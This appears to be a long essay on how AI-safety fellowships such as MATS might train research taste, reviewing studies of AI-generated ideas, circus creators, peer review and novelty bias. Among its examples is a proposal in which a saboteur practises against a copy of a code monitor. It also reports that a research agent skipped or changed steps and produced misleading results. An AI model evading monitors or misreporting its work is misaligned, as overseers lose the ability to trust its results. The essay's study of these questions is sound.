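These scores don't show that AI models choose good projects. The best model in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed with safety researchers on which proposal was better in only 60% of pairs, so writing a convincing assessment may be much easier than picking the better project. This is a problem for both MATS and learners, because a fellow could learn to write convincing assessments without learning to choose good projects.

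For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS moved its standardised assessments to before applicants choose streams. That should remove much of the difference between people who take the test and people who don't, but not the problem of AI use.

Neel Nanda runs a separate selection process that directly tests how well applicants produce research. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, he says his ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant picks a hypothesis about the inside of a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the result. He wants to see taste in the choice of problem and in the decisions along the way. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports on 14 of his trainees who had failed the central review of applicants' records. Eight were still ranked, mostly through his process. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that a mentor who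 looks at a project sees something that the record leaves out.

### Reviewing ideas before anyone tries them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one idea each. They also paid 79 to review ideas, and 24 people did both. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as safety and mathematics. On average, writers spent 5.5 hours on an idea and reviewers spent 32 minutes on a review.

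The reviewers also scored ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw 49 of the ideas that the model ranked highest and 49 that Si had picked from the same pool. To hide who had written what, the team had a model rewrite every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content.

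On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty, compared with 5.64 for the model's top choices and 5.81 for the ones Si picked. Overall scores were closer, at 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34 respectively. The human ideas weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their ideas during the study, and on average the writers ranked their submissions in only the top 43% of their past ideas.

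Claude was better at producing ideas than at judging them. Reviewers liked its ideas at least as much as the human ones, but its rankings matched their judgments on the best and worst quarters of ideas only 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The ideas Si chose from the same pool scored about half a point higher overall than the ones Claude chose, although chance could just about explain that gap. People might have the same imbalance, but a model's results are poor evidence of that.

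Human reviewers didn't agree with each other much more than that. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time. Similar comparisons for finished papers gave 66% at one machine learning conference and 72% at another. The researchers suggest that reviewers agree more about papers because they can see the results.

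Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). This was true even though reviewers noticed practical problems. One warned that a plan required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, which takes many expensive chips.

### What changed when researchers carried the ideas out

In the follow-up, researchers carried out 43 of the ideas. Each researcher chose some topics, and Si and colleagues then assigned them a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers had three months and could change the details of the experiments but not the method. The new reviewers saw the papers and code but didn't know whether a person or a model had come up with each idea.

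| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Part of the fall was probably chance too, because unusually high scores tend to drop when new people judge the same thing. The AI ideas in the follow-up had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the average for all AI ideas in the first study was about 5.5. This could account for up to half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

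Among the AI ideas, those that most excited reviewers on paper tended to excite them less afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.02, so this doesn't establish a negative relationship, but it gives no support for treating initial excitement as a good sign.

Finding some of the faults did not require running an experiment. One AI proposal called for a set of ethical dilemmas that doesn't exist. Another, about adapting a model's answers to different cultures, relied on two text datasets that lacked the social information it needed. A reviewer could have caught both problems in ten minutes by looking up the datasets.

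The same proposal about cultures included a plan for native speakers to rate the answers, and one of the first reviewers thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved without human ratings. Researchers dropped a planned human study like this one from six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

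A reviewer could also have estimated the cost. Suppose the study needed three people to rate each of 200 answers in each of five languages, at two minutes a rating. That would take 100 hours, or $2,000 at the $20 an hour that Si and colleagues paid their own researchers. Finding speakers of all five languages would take additional time. A reviewer who did this sum could have asked whether the idea would still be exciting without the ratings.

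Other faults appeared only when someone ran the experiment. One method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers who had assumed a method would work had not forecast how well it would do. One researcher found an idea so vague that they would have had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues dropped it from the study.

### Newer evidence on AI ideas

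Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so its scores don't show how people compare with AI now. The study is more useful as evidence about reviewers, who had to judge both human and AI ideas without results.

Newer work still finds differences between human and AI ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals by AI agents with papers that researchers published later. Among ideas with no match in the other group, experts who didn't know the source judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. This comparison favours the human ideas because researchers had already carried them out. *rTaste* (2026) cites research showing that AI agents' ideas tend to stay close to the papers they started from.

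AI reviewers may also make different mistakes from human ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviewers. The people in Si's first study seem to have done the opposite. A learner who gets feedback from only one kind of reviewer could pick up the same habit.

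### Forecasting which circus acts will succeed

The best evidence that producing ideas might improve judgment comes from a study of circus professionals. *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) compared how well people who create acts and managers who decide which acts go into a show could predict which new acts would succeed.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes the design of Berg's study. Berg recruited 339 circus professionals from 43 countries (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 people from outside the industry. Each watched 10 videos from a pool of 100 and predicted what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then showed 13,248 members of the public one video each. They rated it, could share it, and could give the performers part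 of a small cash bonus.

Creators predicted the public's reactions to other people's acts more accurately than managers did, and managers did no better than outsiders. People who did both jobs were more accurate than managers but less accurate than creators. The creators' advantage over managers was mainly on unusual acts, including some of the biggest successes, and it disappeared when creators judged their own acts, which they overrated.

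Lee (2016) reports that most of the managers had once been creators, so they didn't simply lack experience creating. Berg thinks the manager's job itself may undermine good taste. He thinks creators first search widely for new combinations and then evaluate them, while managers go straight to evaluating and compare each act with what worked in the past. People who become managers may also have already differed from those who keep performing, and comparing people already in those jobs can't rule this out.

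Creators who had succeeded with poor acts lost their advantage over managers, perhaps because they had learned the wrong lesson from a lucky result. Henrich Greve, who edited the journal that published the study, writes that creators with a strong record were especially bad at judging acts, and he suspects overconfidence. A researcher with one famous paper might likewise trust their taste too much.

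### Thinking of ideas before judging them

Berg tested his explanation in a laboratory experiment. He randomly assigned some people to come up with ideas for new products and others to write criteria for judging such ideas. Everyone then ranked the same four products, which he had already tested with consumers. The people who had generated ideas were significantly more likely to put the most successful product first.

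Random assignment rules out that the two groups differed in talent to begin with. But the best of the four products was also highly novel. Coming up with ideas may have made people better judges, or it may only have made them like novelty more, and in this test either would have led them to the right answer. To tell these apart, Berg would need a second set of products in which the novel one flopped. If the people who had generated ideas still ranked it first, the exercise would have changed their preferences without improving their judgment.

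Berg's wording became more cautious over time. In an early abstract, he called the laboratory results causal evidence for his explanation, but in a later one, in the Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research*, he wrote only that the creators' advantage "may be tied to" their combining both kinds of thinking.

### From the circus to research

Berg's results are hard to apply to research for two reasons. His professionals watched finished acts, which is closer to reading a paper than a proposal. They were also predicting what a circus audience would enjoy, which the audience can't be wrong about, whereas a conference can admire a method for detecting deceptive AI that doesn't detect deception. Researchers who are good at predicting what their colleagues will admire may be no better at predicting what works.

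Research also has few pure managers, since most people who review proposals are researchers themselves. All of Si's idea reviewers had published papers, so they had the experience that Berg recommends, but they agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

The two lines of research point to opposite mistakes. Circus managers undervalued unusual acts, while Si's reviewers gave high scores to novel ideas that later disappointed. If coming up with ideas makes people favor novelty more, it would help the managers but could make Si's reviewers worse. Fellowships should therefore find out which mistake their reviewers make before trying to correct it.

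In a 2021 piece from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Berg advises managers never to stop being creators. A fellowship could easily try this. Before fellows review a proposal on whether monitors catch sabotaged code, they could spend ten minutes writing down three ways they would study the question. A fellow who has thought of letting the saboteur practise against a copy of the monitor will notice if the proposal leaves this out. But the fellow might also mark down a good proposal for taking a different approach, since creators in Berg's study overrated their own work.

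### What a reviewer does not practise

Reviewers don't have to find a research problem, because the proposal already states one. MATS gave its test-takers a research direction, and even the idea writers in Si's study chose from seven topics. A fellow who can spot the weaknesses in a proposal about AI monitors may still read incident reports without noticing that nobody has measured how often staff ignore a monitor's warnings. To practise finding problems, the fellow has to start with something messier than a proposal, such as transcripts or a week of odd results.

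Reviewers also don't have to commit to any of the ideas they judge. A reviewer can give six proposals a 7 and move on to the next set, but a researcher with four months can carry out only one of them and has to give up the other five. A mentor can add some of this pressure by asking fellows to choose one proposal out of six, say what they would expect to find after two weeks, and name a result that would make them stop, though this will still feel different from spending two weeks on the project.

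The biggest difference is that carrying out an idea shows where the plan fails. In the time one of Si's researchers took to carry out an idea, a reviewer could have assessed almost 200. This makes reviewing attractive as practice, but those reviews wouldn't have shown whether any of the methods worked. The researcher learned which dataset was missing, what was too expensive, and whether the method did better than a simple prompt.

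After reviewing a proposal, a fellow could spend a day opening the dataset, running the simplest alternative on 20 examples, and working out what the human ratings would cost. AI agents could do more of the work. *rTaste* describes projects that train a model to score hypotheses by running every candidate idea. A fellow could similarly predict the results of 30 small experiments, have agents run them, and check which predictions failed. The agents' code would need checking, because Si's team found in 2024 that an agent often skipped or changed steps and produced misleading results. Small experiments also favour ideas that produce results quickly, so the fellow would get little practice with ideas that take months to test.

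## What people learn from giving and from receiving critiques

Fellows who review one another's proposals practise finding faults in someone else's plan and dealing with the faults others find in theirs. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of what alignment fellows learn from either. MATS asked its fellows to rate their own progress but had no comparison group. The closest experiments are on students writing essays and lab reports and, in a few cases, on professional reviewers. Nearly all measure the quality of writing or reviews, so they are only indirect evidence about research taste.

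Most results below are effect sizes. An effect size is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect size of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscored about 69% of the other group, and 0.2 means about 58%.

### Giving compared with receiving

The best-known experiment, in *To give is better than to receive* (Lundstrom and Baker, 2009), involved 91 people learning English in nine writing classes at Brigham Young University. For a semester, 45 of them (the givers) practised reviewing and 46 (the receivers) practised using reviews. Both groups worked on the same sample essays by students outside their class. For example, a giver might write a suggestion in the margin for improving the thesis statement, while a receiver got a copy with suggestions already in the margin and used them to rewrite it. Everyone wrote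 a 30-minute essay at the start of the semester and another at the end.

Among beginners, the givers improved more, particularly in organising and developing their ideas, but there was no significant difference among intermediate students. Lundstrom and Baker then looked at intermediate students taking their first English course in the United States, and found that the givers in this subgroup did improve more. They reasoned that these students were probably new to peer review. But *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students?*, a blog post about the experiment, points out that the students may well have met peer review in other countries. The subgroup result is also weak evidence because it emerged only after the researchers divided up a group that had shown no significant difference. Lundstrom's master's thesis, *Teaching Writing Through Peer Revising and Reviewing* (2006),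 which reports on the same 91 students, also found a clearer advantage at the lower level.

The larger problem is that the receivers never got feedback on their own writing, as a fellow does when a mentor comments on their plan. They instead practised applying suggestions to a stranger's essay.

Sotoudehnama and Pilehvari (2016), in *The Impact of Peer Review on EFL Learners' Writing Proficiency*, suspected that differences between teachers and students explained the result, so they repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They recruited 122 women learning English in Tehran, divided them randomly, and analysed 72 whose writing was clearly above or below average at the start. After three rounds of practice, the givers scored 30.6 and the receivers 23.7 on a final essay, marked on six features worth up to 10 points each. The effect size was about 0.9 and was similar for stronger and weaker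 writers. However, the receivers again rewrote other people's essays, this time using comments from the givers, who were learners themselves.

The advantage of giving disappears when receivers get comments on their own work. In *Peer feedback on academic writing* (Huisman and colleagues, 2018), 83 Dutch undergraduates wrote an essay that counted towards their grade. Of these, 46 commented on another student's draft, the other 37 received comments, and then everyone revised. On a ten-point scale, the givers improved by 0.45 and the receivers by 0.42, a difference with an effect size of 0.02. With groups this small, the true effect size could be about 0.4 in either direction.

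The givers kept up even though nobody had told them what was wrong with their essays. Critiquing may not be the reason, because no group revised alone, and students with a week to reread a draft will probably improve it anyway. Improving the same essay is also a poor test of learning, because a receiver can follow a good suggestion without understanding it and then make the same mistake in the next essay.

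Zamorano, Panadero and colleagues (2026), in *Provider versus recipient*, did use a second task. Physical education students in Spain completed one task, gave or received feedback, and then completed another. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. The abstract describes the assignment as random, but according to the methods section, each class group took a single role, so differences between classes could have hidden an effect. Only 95 of the 167 volunteers supplied enough data to analyse.

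Fellows can both give and receive critiques, so it may be more useful to know what giving adds to receiving. Lee (2015) tested this with 96 students writing business plans, which are closer to research proposals than most essays are. Students who both gave and received feedback did better than those who only received it. In a doctoral thesis, Huisman (2018) puts the effect size at 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.89. The benefit could therefore be tiny or large, but this result is a better reason to have fellows review one another than the claim that giving beats receiving.

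### Reviewing compared with reading

A fellow could also learn by only reading other people's proposals, which takes less time, but critiquing them may teach more. In *Learning by reviewing*, Cho and MacArthur (2011) randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to three groups. One group rated and commented on other students' papers, one read the same papers without commenting, and a control group did neither. All the students then wrote a paper of the same kind on a different topic, and the reviewers' papers were significantly better than those of both other groups.

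Huisman calculates an effect size of 1.24 for reviewers compared with the control group, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.90, so the average reviewer would do better than 89% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high. With about 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.64 to be statistically significant, so small studies that report a clear success tend to exaggerate the effect. Wu and Schunn (2021) describe the conditions in this experiment and in Lundstrom and Baker's as somewhat artificial, and note that people usually learn little from a single round of peer review.

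Still, the readers saw the same papers and learned less, so whatever helped the reviewers was more than exposure to examples. Researchers have proposed three main ways in which reviewing could teach:

- Reviewers see how several people handled the same task, including ways that failed. Patchan and Schunn (2015) suggest that writers can use these texts as models of good and bad strategies, though they add that reading alone doesn't seem to be enough.
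- They apply criteria. A student who has to give a paper a score for its evidence is more likely to check the evidence in their own.
- They have to explain what is wrong and how to fix it. That means going from noticing a problem to diagnosing it, which readers can easily skip.

The invented plan for testing an AI monitor shows why the explanation might matter most. A fellow who reads the plan may feel that the experiment is thin. If they score it, they will look for a measure of success and perhaps take off points. But to write a useful comment, they have to notice that the plan doesn't count false alarms. If they are also planning to build a lie detector, they may then realise that a detector could catch every lie by calling every statement a lie, which the comment "the evaluation is weak" would not have helped them see.

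Cho and MacArthur's experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, because the reviewers rated the papers as well as commenting on them, and may have spent more time on them. To test it, researchers would need another group that rated the papers without writing anything. The reviewers who identified more problems and suggested more solutions later wrote better papers, but they may have been better writers from the start.

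Two other studies, which *How does giving comments in peer assessment impact students?* describes in detail, tried to allow for this by taking account of students' first drafts. Li and colleagues (2010) had 43 trainee teachers review two projects each. Those who gave better feedback produced better final projects, while the quality of the feedback they received made no significant difference. Yang and Schunn (2026) call this direct evidence that giving feedback improved students' own performance. That claim is too strong, because nobody assigned students to give good or bad feedback, and a conscientious student will probably both review well and produce a good project. The scoring was also odd, because reviewers earned points for finding a serious problem in each section, so someone reviewing an excellent project could get a low score.

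In the other study, Cho and Cho (2011) analysed comments by 72 physics students on one another's lab reports. Students improved their own reports more if they had commented on weaknesses in the content of individual paragraphs and on strengths in the report as a whole. Comments on grammar and style didn't seem to help the people who wrote them. If this holds for research proposals, fellows should spend their reviewing time on the argument, explain what works, and leave typos to software.

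### Feedback from peers and from teachers

Across 54 controlled studies in schools and universities, students who took part in peer assessment outperformed comparison groups by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. The average for university students was 0.21. It was also 0.21 when the final test took a different form from the peer-assessed work, such as an exam after an assignment, but this second estimate was not clearly above zero. The result for different forms of test is the closest these studies come to testing whether a fellow who reviews proposals will choose better projects. Students both gave and received feedback in nearly all the studies, so the averages can't show which role helped.

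The benefits also vary considerably between settings, and much of that variation remains unexplained (Yu and Schunn, 2023), so a fellowship can't assume that it will get an average result.

*The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* (Huisman, Saab and colleagues, 2019) combined 24 studies of university students. Its main result was an effect size of 0.91 for peer feedback compared with none, but only two studies made that comparison, and one of them, by Cho and MacArthur, measured the effect of giving feedback. In the study closest to writing proposals, by Crossman and Kite (2012), 208 students discussed their drafts face to face with other students. The proposals improved, with an effect size of 0.64, but there was no comparison group, so some of that gain came simply from writing a second draft.

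The meta-analysis found no significant difference between feedback from peers and from teachers. The average effect across three studies was 0.46 in favour of peers, with an interval from −0.44 to 1.36. The individual effect sizes were −0.32, 0.68 and 1.25. The study with the largest effect had only 18 students and compared comments from six peers with comments from one expert. Six readers will probably find more problems than one, even if the one is an expert. In the same study, students with one peer reviewer did not do significantly worse than students with six, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

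Peers may give less useful feedback than mentors on research, even if they match teachers on essays. Another fellow can notice that a plan has no measure of false alarms, but is much less likely to know that two other groups have already run the experiment, or that the method worked on small models and failed on large ones. Beginners may also share mistaken ideas about what matters, and feedback from more of them won't correct that. Peers are most useful for finding faults that are visible in the proposal itself, which lets mentors spend their time on faults that take more knowledge of the field to notice.

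### Scores, comments and rubrics

Xiao and Lucking (2008) had 232 students assess one another's writing, half exchanging only ratings and half exchanging ratings and comments. The group that exchanged comments did better by 0.50, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.76. This is one of the larger experiments in the field, and it suggests that a mentor who rates a list of ideas from 1 to 10 should explain at least some of the ratings.

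It is less clear whether a score adds anything to comments. In studies without a comparison group, which measured only the change from draft to final version, Huisman found an average improvement of 1.39 when students got both scores and comments, compared with 0.48 when they got comments alone. But the courses and assignments differed, and students who also got scores usually had more reviewers. A fellow can learn from a score how serious a comment is, which is easy to misjudge, but nobody has shown that scores improve the next proposal.

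In the Dutch essay experiment, students thought better of feedback that explained its criticisms and said they were more willing to act on it, but neither opinion predicted how much their essays improved. With only 37 students receiving feedback, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, for a fellowship choosing a feedback format, asking fellows which feedback they found useful is not a substitute for looking at their next drafts.

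Support such as rubrics helps reviewers write better feedback, though they may not learn more as a result. *Enhancing the peer-feedback process through instructional support* (Hornstein, Keller and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 studies with 3,806 learners to examine several kinds of support for people giving feedback, including rubrics, training, guiding questions and sentences to complete. The support improved the quality of the feedback (an effect size of 0.72) but had no significant overall effect on what students knew about the subject afterwards.

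General prompts, which would suit any assignment, improved subject knowledge by 0.55, while prompts about the specific content had no significant effect. One possible reason is that a specific prompt lets the reviewer skip the hardest part of the thinking. The prompt "Check whether the plan reports false alarms" will produce a better review of the monitor study. "How could this experiment succeed even if the idea is wrong?" takes more effort to answer, but the reviewer can ask it about any plan, including their own. The difference may also be due to chance or to the particular courses involved, so fellowships should treat general prompts as an idea to try.

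Hornstein and colleagues found no benefit from helping people use the feedback they received, but few studies had tested it.

### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback can also do harm. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from experiments on many kinds of tasks. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance couldn't explain this, and that the difference between praise and criticism couldn't either, because positive feedback could also lower performance.

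Their explanation is that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs people's attention. Feedback helps most when it keeps attention on the task and how to do it. It helps less, and can do harm, when it makes people think about themselves, such as whether they are talented or how they compare with others, because worrying about their ability leaves less attention for the problem. Praise can have the same effect, so telling a fellow "you have great taste" can also do harm.

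Most of the tasks were much simpler than planning research, so we shouldn't expect a third of mentors' comments to backfire. But feedback on research taste is unusually risky because people easily treat taste as a personal quality. If a fellow proposes to work out how a tiny network does arithmetic and a mentor replies, "You're drawn to toy problems," the fellow may get defensive or lose heart. The mentor could make nearly the same criticism by asking, "What would this tell us about a model a thousand times larger?", and the fellow could start working on an answer right away. Similarly, if a fellowship scores research plans and publishes a ranking, fellows will probably think more about their rank than about the missing assumption that lost them ten points.

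### Training professional reviewers

Researchers have also tried to improve the reviews that professionals write. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter et al., 2004) reports a randomised trial with about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Some attended a workshop, some got a package to study at home, and a control group had no training. The training covered what editors want and how to assess a clinical trial. Over the following months, the reviewers assessed papers into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors.

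After the training, both trained groups found about three of the nine errors, and the control group found about two. The reviewers who had studied at home also wrote slightly better reviews, scoring 2.85 on a five-point scale compared with 2.56, but the researchers considered this difference too small to matter to editors. Six months later, neither kind of training had a clear benefit. People who want to become good reviewers probably need repeated practice with feedback, and a single critique workshop at the start of a fellowship is unlikely to achieve much.

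The method is worth copying even though the training had disappointing results. Because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, they knew what a good reviewer should find. A fellowship could take a sound research plan, remove the comparison with a simple baseline, add an assumption that contradicts the threat model, and count how many fellows notice the flaws. This would work only for errors that everyone accepts as errors, so it couldn't test whether fellows recognise a sound plan that isn't worth carrying out.

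Feedback on reviews is now much easier to provide than it was in 2004. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers. It looked for vague criticisms, apparent misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, but 27% of those who received feedback updated their reviews. The updated reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

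This is good evidence that automated feedback can improve a review, but not that the reviewer learned anything. Someone might replace "the experiments are limited" with a specific request when prompted by the system, then write the same vague sentence the next year. The conference could check for learning by comparing people's later, unassisted reviews. The system also didn't rate the importance of criticisms, so a clear, polite and accurate review of trivial faults could receive no suggestions.

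Professionals pick up knowledge from reviewing. *Does peer reviewing benefit reviewers?* presents data on 104,306 reviewer-manuscript pairs from 60 physics journals. People who reviewed a paper were more than twice as likely to cite it as people who were invited to review it but didn't. This knowledge is useful because knowing what others have tried is part of research taste. But the benefit may come from reading the paper rather than critiquing it, and citing a paper doesn't show better judgment about it.

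### Coaching for grant applications

Grant-writing programmes most resemble fellowships, because participants get critiques of a proposal before they carry it out. In the United States, the National Research Mentoring Network runs coaching groups for early-career biomedical researchers. Over several months, participants critique each other's drafts of real grant applications, get comments from coaches, and revise their own drafts before submitting them for a funding decision.

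Weber-Main and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial comparing four versions of this coaching, which differed in how long the coaching lasted and in how participants worked with scientific advisers. The results can help a programme decide how much coaching to offer, but they can't show how participants would have done without any, because every group received some. Success rates among people who choose to join don't isolate the effect of the coaching either, because those people already intend to apply and may be more determined than others.

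Funding is also an incomplete measure of taste. A coach who has sat on review panels can improve someone's chances without changing the project, by teaching them to put the main question on the first page, but might also persuade them to drop an unworkable experiment. To separate changes in presentation from changes in the project, researchers could have experts judge summaries of the projects from before and after coaching, all rewritten in the same style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas.

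### Choosing a format

Expert time is the main constraint. At the pace of Si's idea reviewers, a mentor could review about four plans in two hours. In the same time, eight fellows' critiques of each other's plans could get 15 minutes each from the mentor, who would say which objection was strongest and what the critic had missed. Every fellow would then give a critique, receive one, and find out how good theirs was. The mentor would see each plan only briefly, so this works best if they have already warned fellows about any plans that others have tried.

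No experiment has compared all the formats in the table. The evidence on counterexamples and discussion is about judging ideas and doesn't measure what people learn. The times come from studies of short texts, and a full research plan would take longer.

| Format | Evidence | Expert time | Fit with work that has no known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Students who got only ratings did worse than those who also got comments, by 0.50 | Very low, since a mentor can rate many ideas in an hour | Poor alone, because the learner can't tell a reason from a prejudice |
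| Rubric | Help such as rubrics improves reviewers' feedback by 0.72, with no clear overall gain in knowledge | About 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique | Fair, because judges can assess the reasoning, but a well-described weak project can score highly |
| Written comments | Better than ratings alone; students who reviewed papers later wrote better ones than students who only read them | About 32 minutes for a research idea | Good if each comment names a claim that the author can check |
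| Counterexample | No controlled study of learning; in the ELK contest, a few counterexamples answered most proposals | High for a new one, low when an old one applies | Good for plans that must never fail, poor for plans that only need to work usually |
| Discussion in pairs | No controlled study of learning; safety researchers' agreement on confident judgments went from 59% to 68%, which could be chance | About 20 minutes for a short proposal, counting both experts | Good for misreadings and gaps in knowledge, poor for differences in what people value |

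## Whether practice in critique makes people too sceptical of new ideas

Most critique exercises reward people for finding faults. A fellow who does them for several months may get better at telling good plans from bad ones, or may only become more critical of both. If the latter happens across a whole field, the field could lose ideas that need time to develop.

### Three claims about scepticism

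People who worry about this often combine three claims that could each be true without the others: reviewers undervalue novel ideas, critics gain status by being negative, and practising critique changes how a person judges ideas later. A grant panel might undervalue novelty even if none of its members had ever practised critique, and a critic might gain status from a negative review that is also correct.

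The claims need different evidence. To test whether reviewers undervalue novelty, you would compare their scores for novel and ordinary proposals of equal merit, which is difficult because nobody knows how the rejected ones would have turned out. To test whether negativity earns status, you can show people a favourable and an unfavourable version of the same review and ask what they think of the writer. To test whether scepticism learned through critique carries over to judging new ideas, you would ask people who have practised critique and a comparison group who haven't to judge past projects without seeing the results.

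That last test also has to separate strictness from skill. Suppose a fellow judges 40 past projects, of which 10 succeeded. Before a season of critique, she approves 7 of the successes and 9 of the 30 failures. Afterwards she approves only 3 of the failures. If she has only raised her standard, she should now approve about 4 of the successes (assuming her impressions of both groups follow bell curves). If she still approves 6, her judgment has probably improved, although with only ten successes the difference could be luck. Comparing her AUC before and after would also separate the two, because AUC depends only on how she ranks the projects, and taking two points off every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

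Whether someone judges ideas too strictly depends on how much harm their mistakes do. A fellow with twenty ideas and time for one loses little by rejecting several good ones. The field loses more if all its reviewers reject the same good idea, because then nobody tries it.

### Novel grant proposals

The best-known evidence that reviewers mark down novelty comes from medicine. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school running a grant competition on hormone-related diseases. The competition drew 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The team had 142 of the school's researchers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who wrote them.

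The team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A librarian assigned the keywords from a standard medical list. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 11 were new, the share would be one sixth.

The most novel proposal would score an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.9), after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty went with higher scores, but the most novel fifth accounted for most of the overall drop.

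This estimate is less reliable than it looks. It uses 689 scores, but each proposal had about 14 reviewers, so the scores cover only around 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth would be about ten. Anything else those ten had in common could affect the result. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier working paper by the same team, reported a smaller effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowering a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

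Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but couldn't control how novel the proposals were. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores were fair. The study therefore doesn't show whether these reviewers were wrong to give very novel proposals lower scores.

Safety researchers may instead favour new ideas, since those who scored proposals for Baig and colleagues tended to prefer the ones that AI models rated as more novel.

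### When reviewers see one another's scores

Scepticism may also spread between reviewers. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested this in two medical grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other experts, and could then change their own.

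Reviewers who saw lower scores than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. After seeing lower scores, they wrote more about the proposal itself, and often found weaknesses they hadn't mentioned before. After seeing similar or higher scores, they were more likely to write that they were confident in their judgment or agreed with the others.

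Suppose two reviewers give one proposal a 7 and a 3, and another proposal two 5s, so both average 5. If the reviewers see each other's scores for the divisive proposal and react like those in the study, the 7 becomes 6.24 and the 3 becomes 3.45, so the average falls to about 4.85. The other proposal stays at 5, so discussion alone would put the divisive one slightly behind.

But the asymmetry may be smaller than this. A reviewer who has given the top score can only be shown lower ones, and may have more reason to reconsider than someone who gave a moderate score. Lane and colleagues also looked only at middling scores, which could be randomly paired with higher or lower ones. In the simplest analysis, these scores fell by 0.63 when reviewers saw lower ones and rose by 0.56 when they saw higher ones. The divisive proposal would then lose only about 0.03 points. When they compared each reviewer's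 reactions across several proposals, the fall was 0.91 and the rise 0.51, but those estimates have wide margins of error.

Lane and colleagues also did not measure how reviewers treat novelty. They call a choice conservative if it favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths and some weaknesses. This would hurt novel proposals only if they divide reviewers more than other proposals do, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) expect. They argue in *Choose Your Moments* that funders who average reviewers' scores tend to reject novel ideas, because such ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. That is plausible, but Boudreau and colleagues looked for a wider spread of scores among the novel medical proposals and didn't find one.

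### Finished papers

Novelty seems to help a paper get accepted once the research is done. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues analysed about 27,000 papers submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022). They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32% of the papers on average, and accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

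The peer reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty, and the preference for it came mainly from editors. Among papers that reviewers had liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often, and 18 points more often at *Cell*, a leading biology journal. Papers whose references were mostly conventional combinations also had a 20-point advantage over the least conventional ones, so the papers with the best chance combined an unusual element with many ordinary ones.

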